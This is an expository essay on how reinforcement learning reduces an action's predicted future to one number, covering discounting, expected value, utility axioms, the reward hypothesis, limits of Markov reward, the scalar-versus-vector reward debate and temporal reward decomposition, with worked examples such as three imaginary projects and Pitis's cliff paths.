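# Reducing an action's predicted long-run effects to a single number, and what that costs

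## From a predicted future to one number

An action's effects unfold over time and can't be predicted with certainty, so choosing between actions by their effects means comparing sets of possible futures. The usual method is to assign each action a number and take the action with the highest. Decision theorists, who study rational choice, use this method, as do many moral philosophers who judge acts by their outcomes. Engineers have also built it into reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from experience to maximize the total of a numerical signal. The method matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because a system that keeps only an action's number loses the prediction behind it, and a later decision may depend on that prediction.

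### Trajectories, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning has the most exact vocabulary for this. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, in which time advances in steps. At each step the world is in some *state*, the *agent* (the person or system that chooses) takes an *action*, and the world moves to a new state. The next state may be partly random, but its probabilities depend only on the present state and action. This condition is less restrictive than it looks, because a modeller can always enlarge the state to include whatever matters from the past, as Murphy points out in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

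A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state, possibly with some randomness. A *trajectory* is one possible future, a sequence of states and actions over time. If the agent starts in state s₀, takes action a₀ and follows a policy π from then on, the probability of any one trajectory is a product of alternating terms:

p(trajectory) = p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

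The p terms give the chance that the world moves to each new state, and the π terms give the chance that the policy picks each later action. The full prediction for a₀ lists every trajectory with its probability. An action's long-run effects depend on what the agent does later, so every prediction of them assumes a policy.

The *reward*, rₜ, is a number for a single step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along one trajectory, usually with a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. The *value* of an action, or its Q-value, is the average return over all the trajectories that may follow it:

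Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here Σ sums over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, and E is the probability-weighted average, given that the agent starts in s, takes a and then follows its policy.

### Three reductions

That line contains three operations, and each discards something. Three imaginary ten-year projects help distinguish the operations. Steady yields 1 a year. Late yields nothing for nine years and 10 in the tenth. A fair coin toss at the start decides whether Risky yields 3 a year or minus 1 a year for all ten years.

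Someone has to turn each state of the world into a number before they can write "1 a year". The yearly figure already includes who benefits from the project and what it uses up, but neither can be recovered from it. Card and Smith (2020) discuss the most common rule for this step in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, which puts outcome-based ethics into the notation of machine learning. This is the utilitarian rule, which adds up the well-being of everyone in the state. They object that any function that maps the welfare of many people to a single number will give very different distributions the same score. Under the utilitarian rule, a state in which ten people have 1 each scores the same as a state in which one person has 10 and nine have nothing.

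The next step is to add up the yearly numbers along each trajectory. Without discounting, Steady and Late both total 10, and Risky totals 30 or −10. With γ = 0.9 and the first year at full weight, Steady's return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on for ten terms, or 6.51. Late's is 10 × 0.9⁹, or 3.87. Risky's is 19.54 after a good coin flip and −6.51 after a bad one.

Murphy gives two reasons for using γ. It keeps the sum finite when the process has no end, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours earlier rewards: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives in 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives in 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) interprets 1 − γ as the risk, at every step, that the agent permanently enters a "death" state with no reward. On this reading, Late's 3.87 is its 10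 units times a 39 per cent chance that the project is still running in year ten. The arithmetic is the same on both readings, so readers can't tell from the discounted sum whether its author was impatient or expected the project to end early.

The last step is to average over chance. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, distinguishes the return from a state from the expected value of that return, and calls only the expected value the "value function". Steady and Late each have only one possible return, so their expected value is the same as their return. Risky has two possible returns, which average 6.51.

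| Project | Yearly reward | Total without discounting | Return at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 10 | 6.51 | 6.51 |
| Late | 0 for nine years, then 10 | 10 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Risky | 3 or −1, at equal odds | 30 or −10 | 19.54 or −6.51 | 6.51 |

Without discounting, all three projects have a value of 10. Discounting separates Late from the others, but no choice of γ separates Steady from Risky, because Risky's average reward is 1 in every year.

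The operations need not come in this order. Card and Smith first value all the consequences of an act together, then average over chance, and only then split the result into a discounted sum over time. They add that they make this split for convenience and that consequentialism does not require it. Once there are yearly numbers, summing first and averaging first give the same final figure, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. But the intermediate results lose different information. Summing first still shows that Risky may end at minus 6.51, but no longer shows what happens in each year. The yearly schedule that results from averaging first shows Late's delay, but is identical for Risky and Steady.

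An agent can also deliberately stop before reducing its predictions to a single number. It can keep the return distribution, which lists the possible returns with their probabilities, and skip only the final averaging. Or it can keep the successor measure, which gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state, and decide later what each state is worth.

### Why agents reduce the prediction at all

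To choose between actions, an agent must rank the probability distributions over futures that they lead to, and these distributions have no built-in order. Ranking the outcomes themselves does not help much. *Values*, a reference page on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they represent their goals), gives a small example. Going left leaves the world as it is, while going right leads to either a good outcome or a bad one. An agent that knows only that good beats neutral and neutral beats bad cannot decide, because the decision depends on the odds and on how much better or worse than neutral the outcomes are. The usual remedy is to assign each whole outcome a number, called its *utility*, such that the agent prefers whichever action has the higher average utility. Such numbers exist when the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

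*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that a reward of 7 means nothing until it is connected to a preference. Two utility functions that differ only in scale and starting point represent the same preferences. Doubling all the yearly figures in the example changes the three values to 13.03, 7.75 and 13.03, but gives nobody a reason to choose differently. Only the order of the values matters and, where chance is involved, the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

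A ranking could in principle come at the last moment, from a fresh look at every trajectory. Cost is what rules this out. Take a world with just three states, in which each state can lead to any of the three. Over thirty steps a fixed policy has about 206 trillion possible trajectories. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, avoids the enumeration. In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings at once plus the discounted average value of the situation it leads to. In symbols,

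Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. For an agent that will always act as well as possible, the best available action takes the place of the policy's:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

The equation holds because the rewards from tomorrow onwards form a return of their own, which is multiplied by γ when it is counted in today's return. Late is worth 10 at the start of year ten, 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the start of year nine, 8.1 a year earlier, and so on back to 3.87 in year one. Each step uses the value from the previous step and no other information about the future. In the three-state world, the same backward pass takes 270 multiplications by a probability (thirty steps, three states, three possible successors each).

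An agent that has stored the Q-values does not need to look ahead. It chooses the available action with the largest value. A complete table is rarely possible in real problems because each feature used to describe a state multiplies the number of states, so twenty yes-or-no features make over a million. Engineers then fit a function, often a neural network, that approximates the table.

Learning systems often never form the full prediction. Murphy contrasts two ways to learn values from experience. Monte Carlo estimation runs the policy to the end many times and averages the returns. Its estimates are very noisy, and it has to wait for each run to finish. Temporal-difference learning adjusts the stored value after every step, towards the reward just received plus the discounted stored value of the next state. It is usually more efficient, but it can diverge with nonlinear approximators because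 each estimate is updated towards a target that depends on another estimate. A system trained this way has no stored distribution over trajectories to consult later, because it has only updated value estimates using rewards and other value estimates.

### Ranking, information and estimation

Critics of the single number do not all make the same complaint, and the complaints call for different answers.

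One concerns whether the number ranks actions in the right order, which depends on whose preferences count. An investor with hundreds of small, independent projects can reasonably care only about averages, so for that investor a tie between Steady and Risky is correct. For someone who would be bankrupted by a loss of 10, the tie is a mistake, even though the 6.51 and the data behind it are the same.

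Reducing a predicted future to one number almost always loses information. A project that pays 6.51 in its first year and nothing afterwards has the same value as Steady, so nobody could tell from the value alone which project it describes. But losing this information need not change the ranking. The investor with hundreds of projects loses as much of it as anyone else and still chooses well.

A separate problem is that the number may be wrong. If the odds of Risky's good branch are really 60 per cent, its average yearly reward is 1.4 and its value is 9.12, so an agent that assumed even odds has the wrong figure. An agent with the right odds may still go wrong by sampling too little. Risky's two returns lie 26 apart, so an average over ten simulated runs will typically miss the true value by about 4, and an average over a hundred by about 1.3. Murphy shows that if the agent knows the probabilities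 and rewards exactly, each full sweep of updates by the optimal form of the Bellman equation reduces the largest remaining error in the values to at most γ times its previous size. More data and computation bring an estimate closer to 6.51, but the agent still can't recover the two returns from a correct 6.51.

### Early collapse

A *collapse* replaces a distribution over futures with one number. Every agent that picks the highest-numbered action collapses its predictions at some point, and the loss is harmless if this happens last, when no other step needs them. An *early collapse* happens before a step that still needs the distribution.

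Suppose two agents evaluate the three projects, and both plan to choose by discounted average. The first keeps the full predictions, while the second stores only the values 6.51, 3.87 and 6.51. Before either acts, the owner of the money rules out any project that could lose more than 5 in total. The first agent eliminates Risky and picks Steady. The second has two projects tied at 6.51 and, if it breaks ties at random, picks Risky half the time, even though its calculations were correct. The same problem arises if the owner instead decides that all ten years should count equally. The first agent recomputes and finds that Late is worth 10, but the second cannot calculate this from 3.87 without knowing when the money arrives.

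Whether a collapse is "early" depends on how the result will be used afterwards, not on how deep in the calculation it happens. The Bellman equation collapses the future at every state, long before the final choice. If only the expected return matters, this loses no needed information, because the calculation for the preceding state uses only the average. If the owner also limits losses, the same recursion passes back too little, because an average of 6.51 doesn't show that an outcome of minus 10 is possible. So you can't tell whether a stored value is an early collapse by inspecting it, without knowing what the agent or somebody else will still want to do with it.

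The need may also come from a change in the agent itself. *Values* describes what agent-foundations researchers call an ontological crisis, in which an agent's model of the world changes as it learns and its old value function no longer refers to anything in the new model. Stored predictions would not fully solve this, because they also refer to the old states, but they would at least give the agent something to translate into the new model. A more ordinary case is a change of policy. Each Q-value assumes that later choices follow a particular policy. If a person is going to make some of those choices instead, the Q-value describes a future that will not occur, and it does not contain enough information to work out the size of the error.

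## When one number loses nothing

Someone who would be ruined by a loss of 10 cannot safely rank projects by average return, but she can still choose correctly using the right single number. In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which such a number exists. Their result applies to whole outcomes, but reinforcement learning requires a stronger one because it calculates a trajectory's number from the rewards for its individual steps.

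### The four axioms

The axioms apply to preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. An outcome here is a whole trajectory. A ≿ B means A is at least as good as B, A ~ B means indifference, and pA + (1 − p)B is a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. The statements below follow *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), with some everyday examples of violations added.

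| Axiom | Statement | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For all A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A | Someone cannot rank a career in law against one in music, yet is not indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | Someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea |
| Independence | A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1 | Someone prefers an apple to a banana, but prefers the banana once a coin toss may replace either with chocolate |
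| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, there is a p for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B | Someone wants more money but would accept no chance of death, however small, to get it |

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.

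The proof constructs the number from the person's own choices. The undiscounted totals from the three projects are 30, 10 and −10. The best gets a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, the owner is indifferent, for some p, between a sure 10 and a lottery that pays 30 with probability p and −10 otherwise. That p is the utility of 10. If a loss would ruin her, she may need p to be 0.9, and then u(10) = 0.9. By independence, she can replace each outcome in any lottery with its equivalent mixture of best and worst. Every lottery then reduces to a single chance of getting 30, which equals its average utility. That chance is 0.5 for Risky and 0.9 for Steady, so she takes Steady, although both average 10 in money.

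Her fear of ruin is no objection to the single number, because u already includes it. Some common measures of risk do violate independence, and so do many of the choices people made in experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Bowling and colleagues reply to the second point that a goal is distinct from the behaviour used to pursue it, so a person may choose badly and still have goals that satisfy the axioms.

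### From utilities to rewards

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by "goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. This claim is stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, because their utility for a whole trajectory need not be a sum of rewards for its steps.

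Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly what the hypothesis requires. If the reward may depend on the entire past, the four axioms are enough. Let h be the trajectory so far and t the next step (what the agent observes and what it does). The reward for t is the change in utility that it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h·t is h with t added at the end. These changes add up to the utility of the finished trajectory. To compute them, however, someone has to remember everything that has happened, which may be beyond any agent or observer with limited memory. The rewards in ordinary use are *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the latest step. For these the authors need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. For all lotteries A and B over trajectories and every step t,

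1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

Here t·A is A with the step t placed in front of it, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may differ from step to step. The axiom is easier to read in utilities, where it becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

In words, placing the same step before two futures multiplies the difference between their utilities by a factor that depends only on that step. If B is the empty trajectory, with a utility of 0, this gives the recursive form of the Bellman equation, u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), where r(t) is the utility of the step on its own. Bowling and colleagues' main theorem is that a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. To compare policies, they also assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the trajectories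 it produces are always at least as good.

The factor γ(t) covers several familiar cases. If it is the same number below 1 at every step, the result is ordinary discounting. If it is 0 at some step, nothing after that step matters, as at the end of a game. If it is 1 at every step and a step delays one of two equally likely futures, the agent does not care which one is delayed, even if one is much better.

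A diner who likes variety violates the axiom. She prefers meat for dinner after a fish lunch, and fish after a meat lunch. The value of a meat dinner minus that of a fish dinner is then positive when t is a fish lunch and negative when t is a meat lunch. But the axiom requires each difference to be the same number multiplied by γ(t), which cannot be negative, so no choice of γ(t) can give the two differences opposite signs. No Markov reward can therefore represent her tastes if each meal is a separate step with no record of the previous one.

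A preference can also break the axiom by requiring a γ(t) above the upper limit of 1. If every later difference in safety matters twice as much to someone once she has a child, γ(t) would have to be 2 at that step. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) use a weaker axiom, "memorylessness", that allows this preference. It requires only that putting the same past before two futures never changes which future is better. Utilities then take the form u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), where τ is the rest of the trajectory and the multiplier m(t) may exceed 1. They need a further axiom, additivity, to get an undiscounted sum.

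### Discount factors that vary

None of these results singles out a fixed discount factor, which is what most reinforcement learning uses. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already argued that a fixed factor excludes some reasonable preferences. He states preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy, and adds three conditions to his version of the four axioms. The agent is indifferent between policies that would lead to identical processes. Its ranking of later plans is the same before and after it commits to an action. And what it would do in the very distant future makes less and less difference. From these he derives

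U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[ U(s′) ]

which is the Bellman equation with a discount factor Γ that depends on the state and the action.

Pitis gives the example of an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back. He assigns utilities to seven routes and asks whether a reward for each step and a fixed γ can reproduce them.

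| Route | Utility assigned | Value with γ fixed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| From the middle path, straight down | 80 | 80 |
| One more step on the middle path, then down | 70 | 70 |
| From the high path, straight down to the low one | 70 | 70 |
| One more step on the high path, then down | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |

With a fixed discount factor γ, the first five utilities determine the rewards. One more step on the middle path lowers a route's value from 80 to 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 80γ. On the high path, the reward is 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), which is positive for every γ below 1. Staying on the middle path forever must therefore be worth more than staying on the high path forever, the opposite of what Pitis assigned. If the factor can vary, all seven utilities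 fit when a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, and a step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875.

Pitis's factor may exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the agent cannot repeat them indefinitely. He gives the high path a factor of 1.2 and supposes that the agent trips and slides to the middle path half the time. If the agent's policy is to stay high for as long as possible and go straight down after a fall, the policy's utility is still finite, at 182.5.

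Pitis also proves that for any fixed factor γ below 1, there is a reward function under which the best policy stays the same and its value equals its true utility. On the cliff, both versions send the agent straight down to the low path. So the ordinary number loses nothing for an agent that can always carry out its best policy, but it may misrank other policies. Suppose a rockfall closes the low path. In Pitis's fitted version, an agent on the high path should stay there, because staying is worth 50 while jumping to the middle path and remaining there is worth −2. With the fixed factor, staying is worth −30 and jumping is worth −20, so the agent jumps.

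### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Another way to test the reward hypothesis is to start from a task and look for a reward that expresses it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) let a designer define a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. They prove that no Markov reward expresses certain tasks of this kind, and that the same is true of some rankings of policies and of trajectories. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state includes only the agent's position.

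The proof is short in a smaller case. The world alternates between two states whatever the agent does, and in each state the agent can go left (L) or right (R). The task is to take the same action in both. There are four policies, which two letters identify: LR, for instance, goes left in the first state and right in the second. The agent visits both states equally often under every policy, so the value of a policy is a contribution x from the first state plus a contribution y from the second, and each depends only on the action taken there:

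LL = x(L) + y(L)
RR = x(R) + y(R)
LR = x(L) + y(R)
RL = x(R) + y(L)

Adding the first two lines gives the same four terms as adding the last two, so LL + RR = LR + RL. Both matching policies therefore can't have higher values than both mixed ones, because LL + RR would then be larger than LR + RL. The designer can make one matching policy the best. For example, with a reward of 1 for L and 0 for R and no discounting, each pass through both states gives 2 to LL, 1 to each mixed policy and 0 to RR. But this ranks RR last, although it is as acceptable as LL.

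Abel and colleagues prove the same result for the opposite case, in which the agent must take different actions in the two states. They add that changing the discount factor, or how actions lead from state to state, does not help.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general condition. A set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if each state has a list of permitted actions and the set contains exactly the policies that always choose from those lists. Given such lists, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. If LL and RR are both optimal, then L and R are permitted in both states, so the mixed policies are optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If mixing the three is optimal,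 each of them is permitted, so playing rock every time is also optimal.

Such failures also occur in randomly generated cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, usually with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies grew less alike. The check takes little computation. A linear program either finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists.

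### What a richer state costs

The natural reply is that the state contained too little. If it also records the last action, a reward of 1 for repeating that action makes "always left" and "always right" both optimal. A Markov reward can represent the diner's tastes once the state at dinner includes what she ate at lunch. Bowling and colleagues accept this reply and point to 2022 follow-up work by Abel and others that constructs such states. In the limit, the state contains the whole past. A utility over whole trajectories then replaces the sum of rewards, and the four original axioms suffice.

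One drawback is the extra memory required. The matching task needs only one extra bit, but other tasks need far more, because the state has to distinguish any two pasts after which the agent would rank its options differently. Pitis shows how to build such a state space, and notes that it may be uncountably infinite even if the world has finitely many states. If no pasts are merged, thirty two-way choices produce more than a billion of them. A designer can instead track the past and give the agent a computed reward, a case that Bowling and colleagues also cover. The agent may then receive a number that it cannot work out from its own observations.

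The reply also makes the claim that an agent maximizes utility uninformative. If every whole trajectory can have its own utility, any consistent behaviour maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the trajectories it produces and 0 to the rest. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention a similar trick for Markov rewards, where the action a desired policy takes gets +1 and any other action gets −1. Even a falling stone maximizes utility in this sense. The claim therefore rules out no behaviour, and whoever assigns the numbers has to know beforehand which behaviour is good. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals as policies on similar grounds, since an intelligent agent would then only have to execute the policy that defines its goal. Claiming that an agent maximizes a Markov reward on a modest state space is informative because some preferences do not fit such a reward. For example,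 if left is the agent's only good choice in the second state after it has gone left in the first, it must also go left there after it has gone right.

### Preferences with gaps

A richer state does not help if the preferences are incomplete. Completeness is the most disputed axiom. It requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them, so the agent cannot treat them as incomparable. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared, and the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 developed a utility theory without the completeness axiom.

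Philosophers distinguish being indifferent between two options from being torn between them by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two identical banknotes will take either one if it comes with an extra penny. Someone torn between law and music may remain torn when the law firm raises its offer slightly, and if she does, she was not indifferent before. Giving each career a single number cannot represent her position, because unequal numbers would mean she already preferred one career, and equal numbers would mean the higher offer settled her choice.

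A set of utility functions can represent her preferences, with the rule that she prefers one option only if every function in the set ranks it higher. If the law career scores 8 for income and 5 for fulfilment, and the music career scores 5 and 8, neither is better on both counts. Raising the law salary to 8.5 leaves law worse on fulfilment, so she still has no preference. If an adviser adds the two scores, law and music tie at 13, and the better-paid law job wins with 13.5. The totals match every preference she has, since anything better on both counts also has a higher total, but they also rank the better-paid law job above music, which she does not. An automated assistant that stored only the totals would spend her money to move her from music into the better-paid law job.

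Defenders of completeness answer that she has to choose something, and that gaps in her preferences make her exploitable. Suppose she holds the better-paid law offer. Because she has no preference between either law offer and the music career, she swaps it for the music career, and then swaps that for the original law offer, which is strictly worse than the one she started with. She can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up, but her choices then depend on what she has turned down before, which a Markov description of her situation would leave out. So someone with incomplete preferences needs memory or some care, but it doesn't follow that she is irrational. Some designs for AI systems that accept shutdown deliberately rely on such gaps.

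According to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, using a reward assumes, among other things, that any two behaviours can be compared. This assumption is harmless when a designer needs only some acceptable choice, because the resulting action is equally acceptable whether the reward breaks a tie or fills in a missing comparison. It becomes harmful when someone later treats the invented comparison as what the person wanted.

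### The dispute over scalar reward

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in "Reward is enough" that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. A squirrel that maximizes its survival in a rich environment has to perceive, remember, plan and deal with other animals, so maximizing one simple signal can require many abilities. They hold that a scalar reward, meaning a single number, can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that methods for the general problem will also solve the special cases. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues has since strengthened their position. Any agent that acts has to settle its trade-offs somehow, and if it does so in line with the five axioms, a scalar reward describes its preferences exactly.

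Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that an agent should receive a vector, with one number for each objective. One of their arguments is that a weighted sum can rule out a policy that someone would prefer. Suppose that three policies have total scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. With any weights that add up to 1, the balanced policy scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5. No choice of weights will therefore select the balanced policy, though a person who cares most about the weaker score would choose it. This is an argument against weighted sums but not against scalars in general, because the lower of the two totals is also a single number, even though it isn't a sum of rewards for separate steps.

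Lexicographic preferences, which put one objective strictly first and use the second only to break ties, are harder to reduce to a single number. If safety comes first and speed second, a safe, fast journey is better than a safe, slow one, and both are better than a crash. No mixture of the fast journey and a crash is exactly as good as the slow journey, because even the smallest chance of a crash makes the mixture worse. This violates continuity, so no utility function can represent these preferences. A designer could put a very large weight on safety instead, but then a small enough chance of a crash would be acceptable in exchange for speed.

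Setting a limit on an average violates independence, as a simplified version of an example from Bowling and colleagues shows. Driving fast scores 1 for speed and −1 for safety, and driving slowly scores 0 and 1. The rule is to maximize average speed while keeping average safety at 0 or above. Driving fast half the time averages 0.5 for speed and 0 for safety, which meets the limit. Always driving fast does not, so the rule prefers driving fast half the time. Suppose each of these options is then mixed equally with driving slowly. Driving fast half the time becomes driving fast a quarter of the time, with an average speed of 0.25. Always driving fast becomes driving fast half the time, which meets the limit and has an average speed of 0.5, so the preference reverses. Someone who insists on the axioms has to call this rule irrational, although many safety regulations set limits of this kind.

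Vamplew and colleagues' strongest argument is that an agent that receives separate scores can adapt when its goals change. While it follows one policy, it can learn others for many possible trade-offs, then switch at once when its goals shift. An agent that has seen only the combined number cannot work out what a different combination would have given. This argument holds even if the preferences satisfy every axiom at every moment. Vamplew and colleagues also respond to the claim that scalars are general by arguing that methods for vectors are more general, since a scalar is a vector of length one.

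Keeping the vector helps only if the agent combines its parts late enough. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) stress in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that the agent must apply a nonlinear utility function to the accumulated totals, not to the reward at each step. In the matching task, the vector can count left and right moves separately over one pass through the two states. LL then totals (2, 0), RR totals (0, 2), and each mixed policy totals (1, 1). Taking the larger count at the end gives 2 for LL and RR and 1 for each mixed policy, as the task requires. Taking the larger count at each step collapses the vector too early, because every step gives 1 and all four policies tie at 2. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves more generally that every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies has a multidimensional Markov reward that characterizes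 it.

Vectors also have a drawback, because according to the 2024 paper, most existing algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, typically two to four. A system based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values would need ten.

Researchers have recently moved from asking whether a scalar is enough to comparing which preferences each way of stating a goal can express and how hard each is to compute with. Abel and Ho compared about a dozen in 2026. They class goals with constraints, lexicographic goals (studied in a 2025 paper by Shakerinava and others) and goals of reaching a satisfactory level as more expressive than Markov reward. They also cite a 2025 paper by Bernardo Ávila Pires and others on goals such as keeping a total within a given range, which the agent can pursue if it keeps a record of what it has accumulated. This record again makes the state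 richer, but only slightly. Abel and Ho suggest that the field may have chosen its rules for combining rewards because they make values easy to compute. If so, the scalar's popularity reflects its convenience and is only weak evidence that people's goals have that form.

### Fixed agents and fixed preferences

Both sides of the dispute can be right, because the theorems that favour the scalar assume the agent's preferences are fixed. Results about tasks usually also assume a fixed environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

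Accounting for ruin in the utility does not help once the owner's preferences change. Suppose she gives a sure total of 8 a utility of 0.88 and Risky a utility of 0.5, then inherits enough money that she cares only about averages. Risky averages 10, so she now prefers it to a sure 8. An adviser who stored only 0.88 and 0.5 cannot work this out, because a certain loss of 5 could also have had a utility of 0.5 when she feared ruin, and it would still be worse than a sure 8. The axioms guarantee that a correct number exists for her old preferences and for her new ones, but not that the new number can be calculated from the old one without the prediction.

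## What is lost about timing

Preferences about delay can change, just as preferences about risk can, and a stored value is no easier to update when they do. The value is a sum of rewards from different steps, and nobody can recover the individual rewards from the total.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give a small example. A drone can fly down and collect four coins worth 1 each, one per step, or fly up to a treasure chest that is worth 4 and takes as long to reach as the fourth coin. With γ = 0.95, flying down has a value of 3.52 and flying up has a value of 3.26. The discounted rewards at each step are:

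down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81
up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

The two routes' values are only 8 per cent apart, but if the battery dies one step early, the drone will have collected three coins on the lower route and none on the upper one. The values don't show this difference because five unknown rewards can't be worked out from a single total.

An agent can work out the five rewards from five totals if each total uses a different discount factor. The total is r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + r₃γ³ + r₄γ⁴, a polynomial in γ, and five points determine a polynomial of degree four. Even a second total gives some information about timing. With γ = 0.5, the total is 0.94 for flying down and 0.25 for flying up, so the rewards for flying up must come much later. An agent can therefore keep the timing by storing either the reward for each step or the totals for several discount factors.

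### Predictions for each step

Towers and colleagues take the first course, which they call *temporal reward decomposition*. Their neural network outputs N + 1 numbers for each action:

E[r₀], γE[r₁], γ²E[r₂], …, γᴺ⁻¹E[rₙ₋₁], and the expected discounted sum of all later rewards

These numbers add up exactly to the Q-value, so the agent still picks the action with the highest total.

Towers and colleagues train such a network by comparing vectors entry by entry. They also tried adding up the outputs and correcting the total, as in ordinary Q-learning, but the separate entries did not converge to the right values. Any vector with the right total has no error by that measure, however the total is divided between steps. In the entry-by-entry method, the first entry should match the reward the agent has just received after each action. The second should match γ times the first entry for the new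 state, because a reward that was one step away is now immediate. The later entries follow the same pattern, except that the last also includes whatever would be shifted past the end of the vector. For instance, after one step down the lower route, the drone's vector begins 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86. Multiplying these by 0.95 and putting the reward of 0 in front gives back the original vector.

They tested the method on trained agents that play Atari video games by estimating Q-values with a neural network, retraining them first on stored experience and then in the game. With N = 25, one retrained agent scored 399 in Breakout (387 before retraining), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (2,433). Because the retrained agents had extra practice, these scores are not evidence that the decomposition improves play, but they suggest that it does little harm. Training ran about 10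 per cent slower, partly because of the retraining procedure.

The vectors contain information that a Q-value omits. In Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. It placed the nearest rewards at particular steps and spread those 30 or more steps away over a wider interval. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the ball's position mattered most to the prediction for the next step, and the bricks mattered more to the prediction for 40 steps ahead. To cover longer futures, each vector entry can span several steps, so six entries of five steps each reach as far as 30 single-step entries.

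Each entry is still an average over possible outcomes. An entry of 0.5 could mean a certain reward of 0.5 or a 50% chance of a reward of 1. Entries of 0.5 at two neighbouring steps could mean one reward whose exact timing is uncertain, or two separate rewards.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predict events as well as rewards. A user defines an outcome, and the method estimates its average at each future step. If the outcome counts 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, that average is the probability of the event at that step. To learn these averages, the method estimates a value Q for every horizon h up to a limit and subtracts neighbouring ones:

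Q(up to step h) − Q(up to step h − 1) = γʰ × (average outcome at step h)

The method can learn from another policy's data, so it can also predict what would follow an action the agent would normally reject. Towers and colleagues combine everything after the last step into one final entry, whereas Ruggeri and colleagues leave that remainder out and calculate how large it could be.

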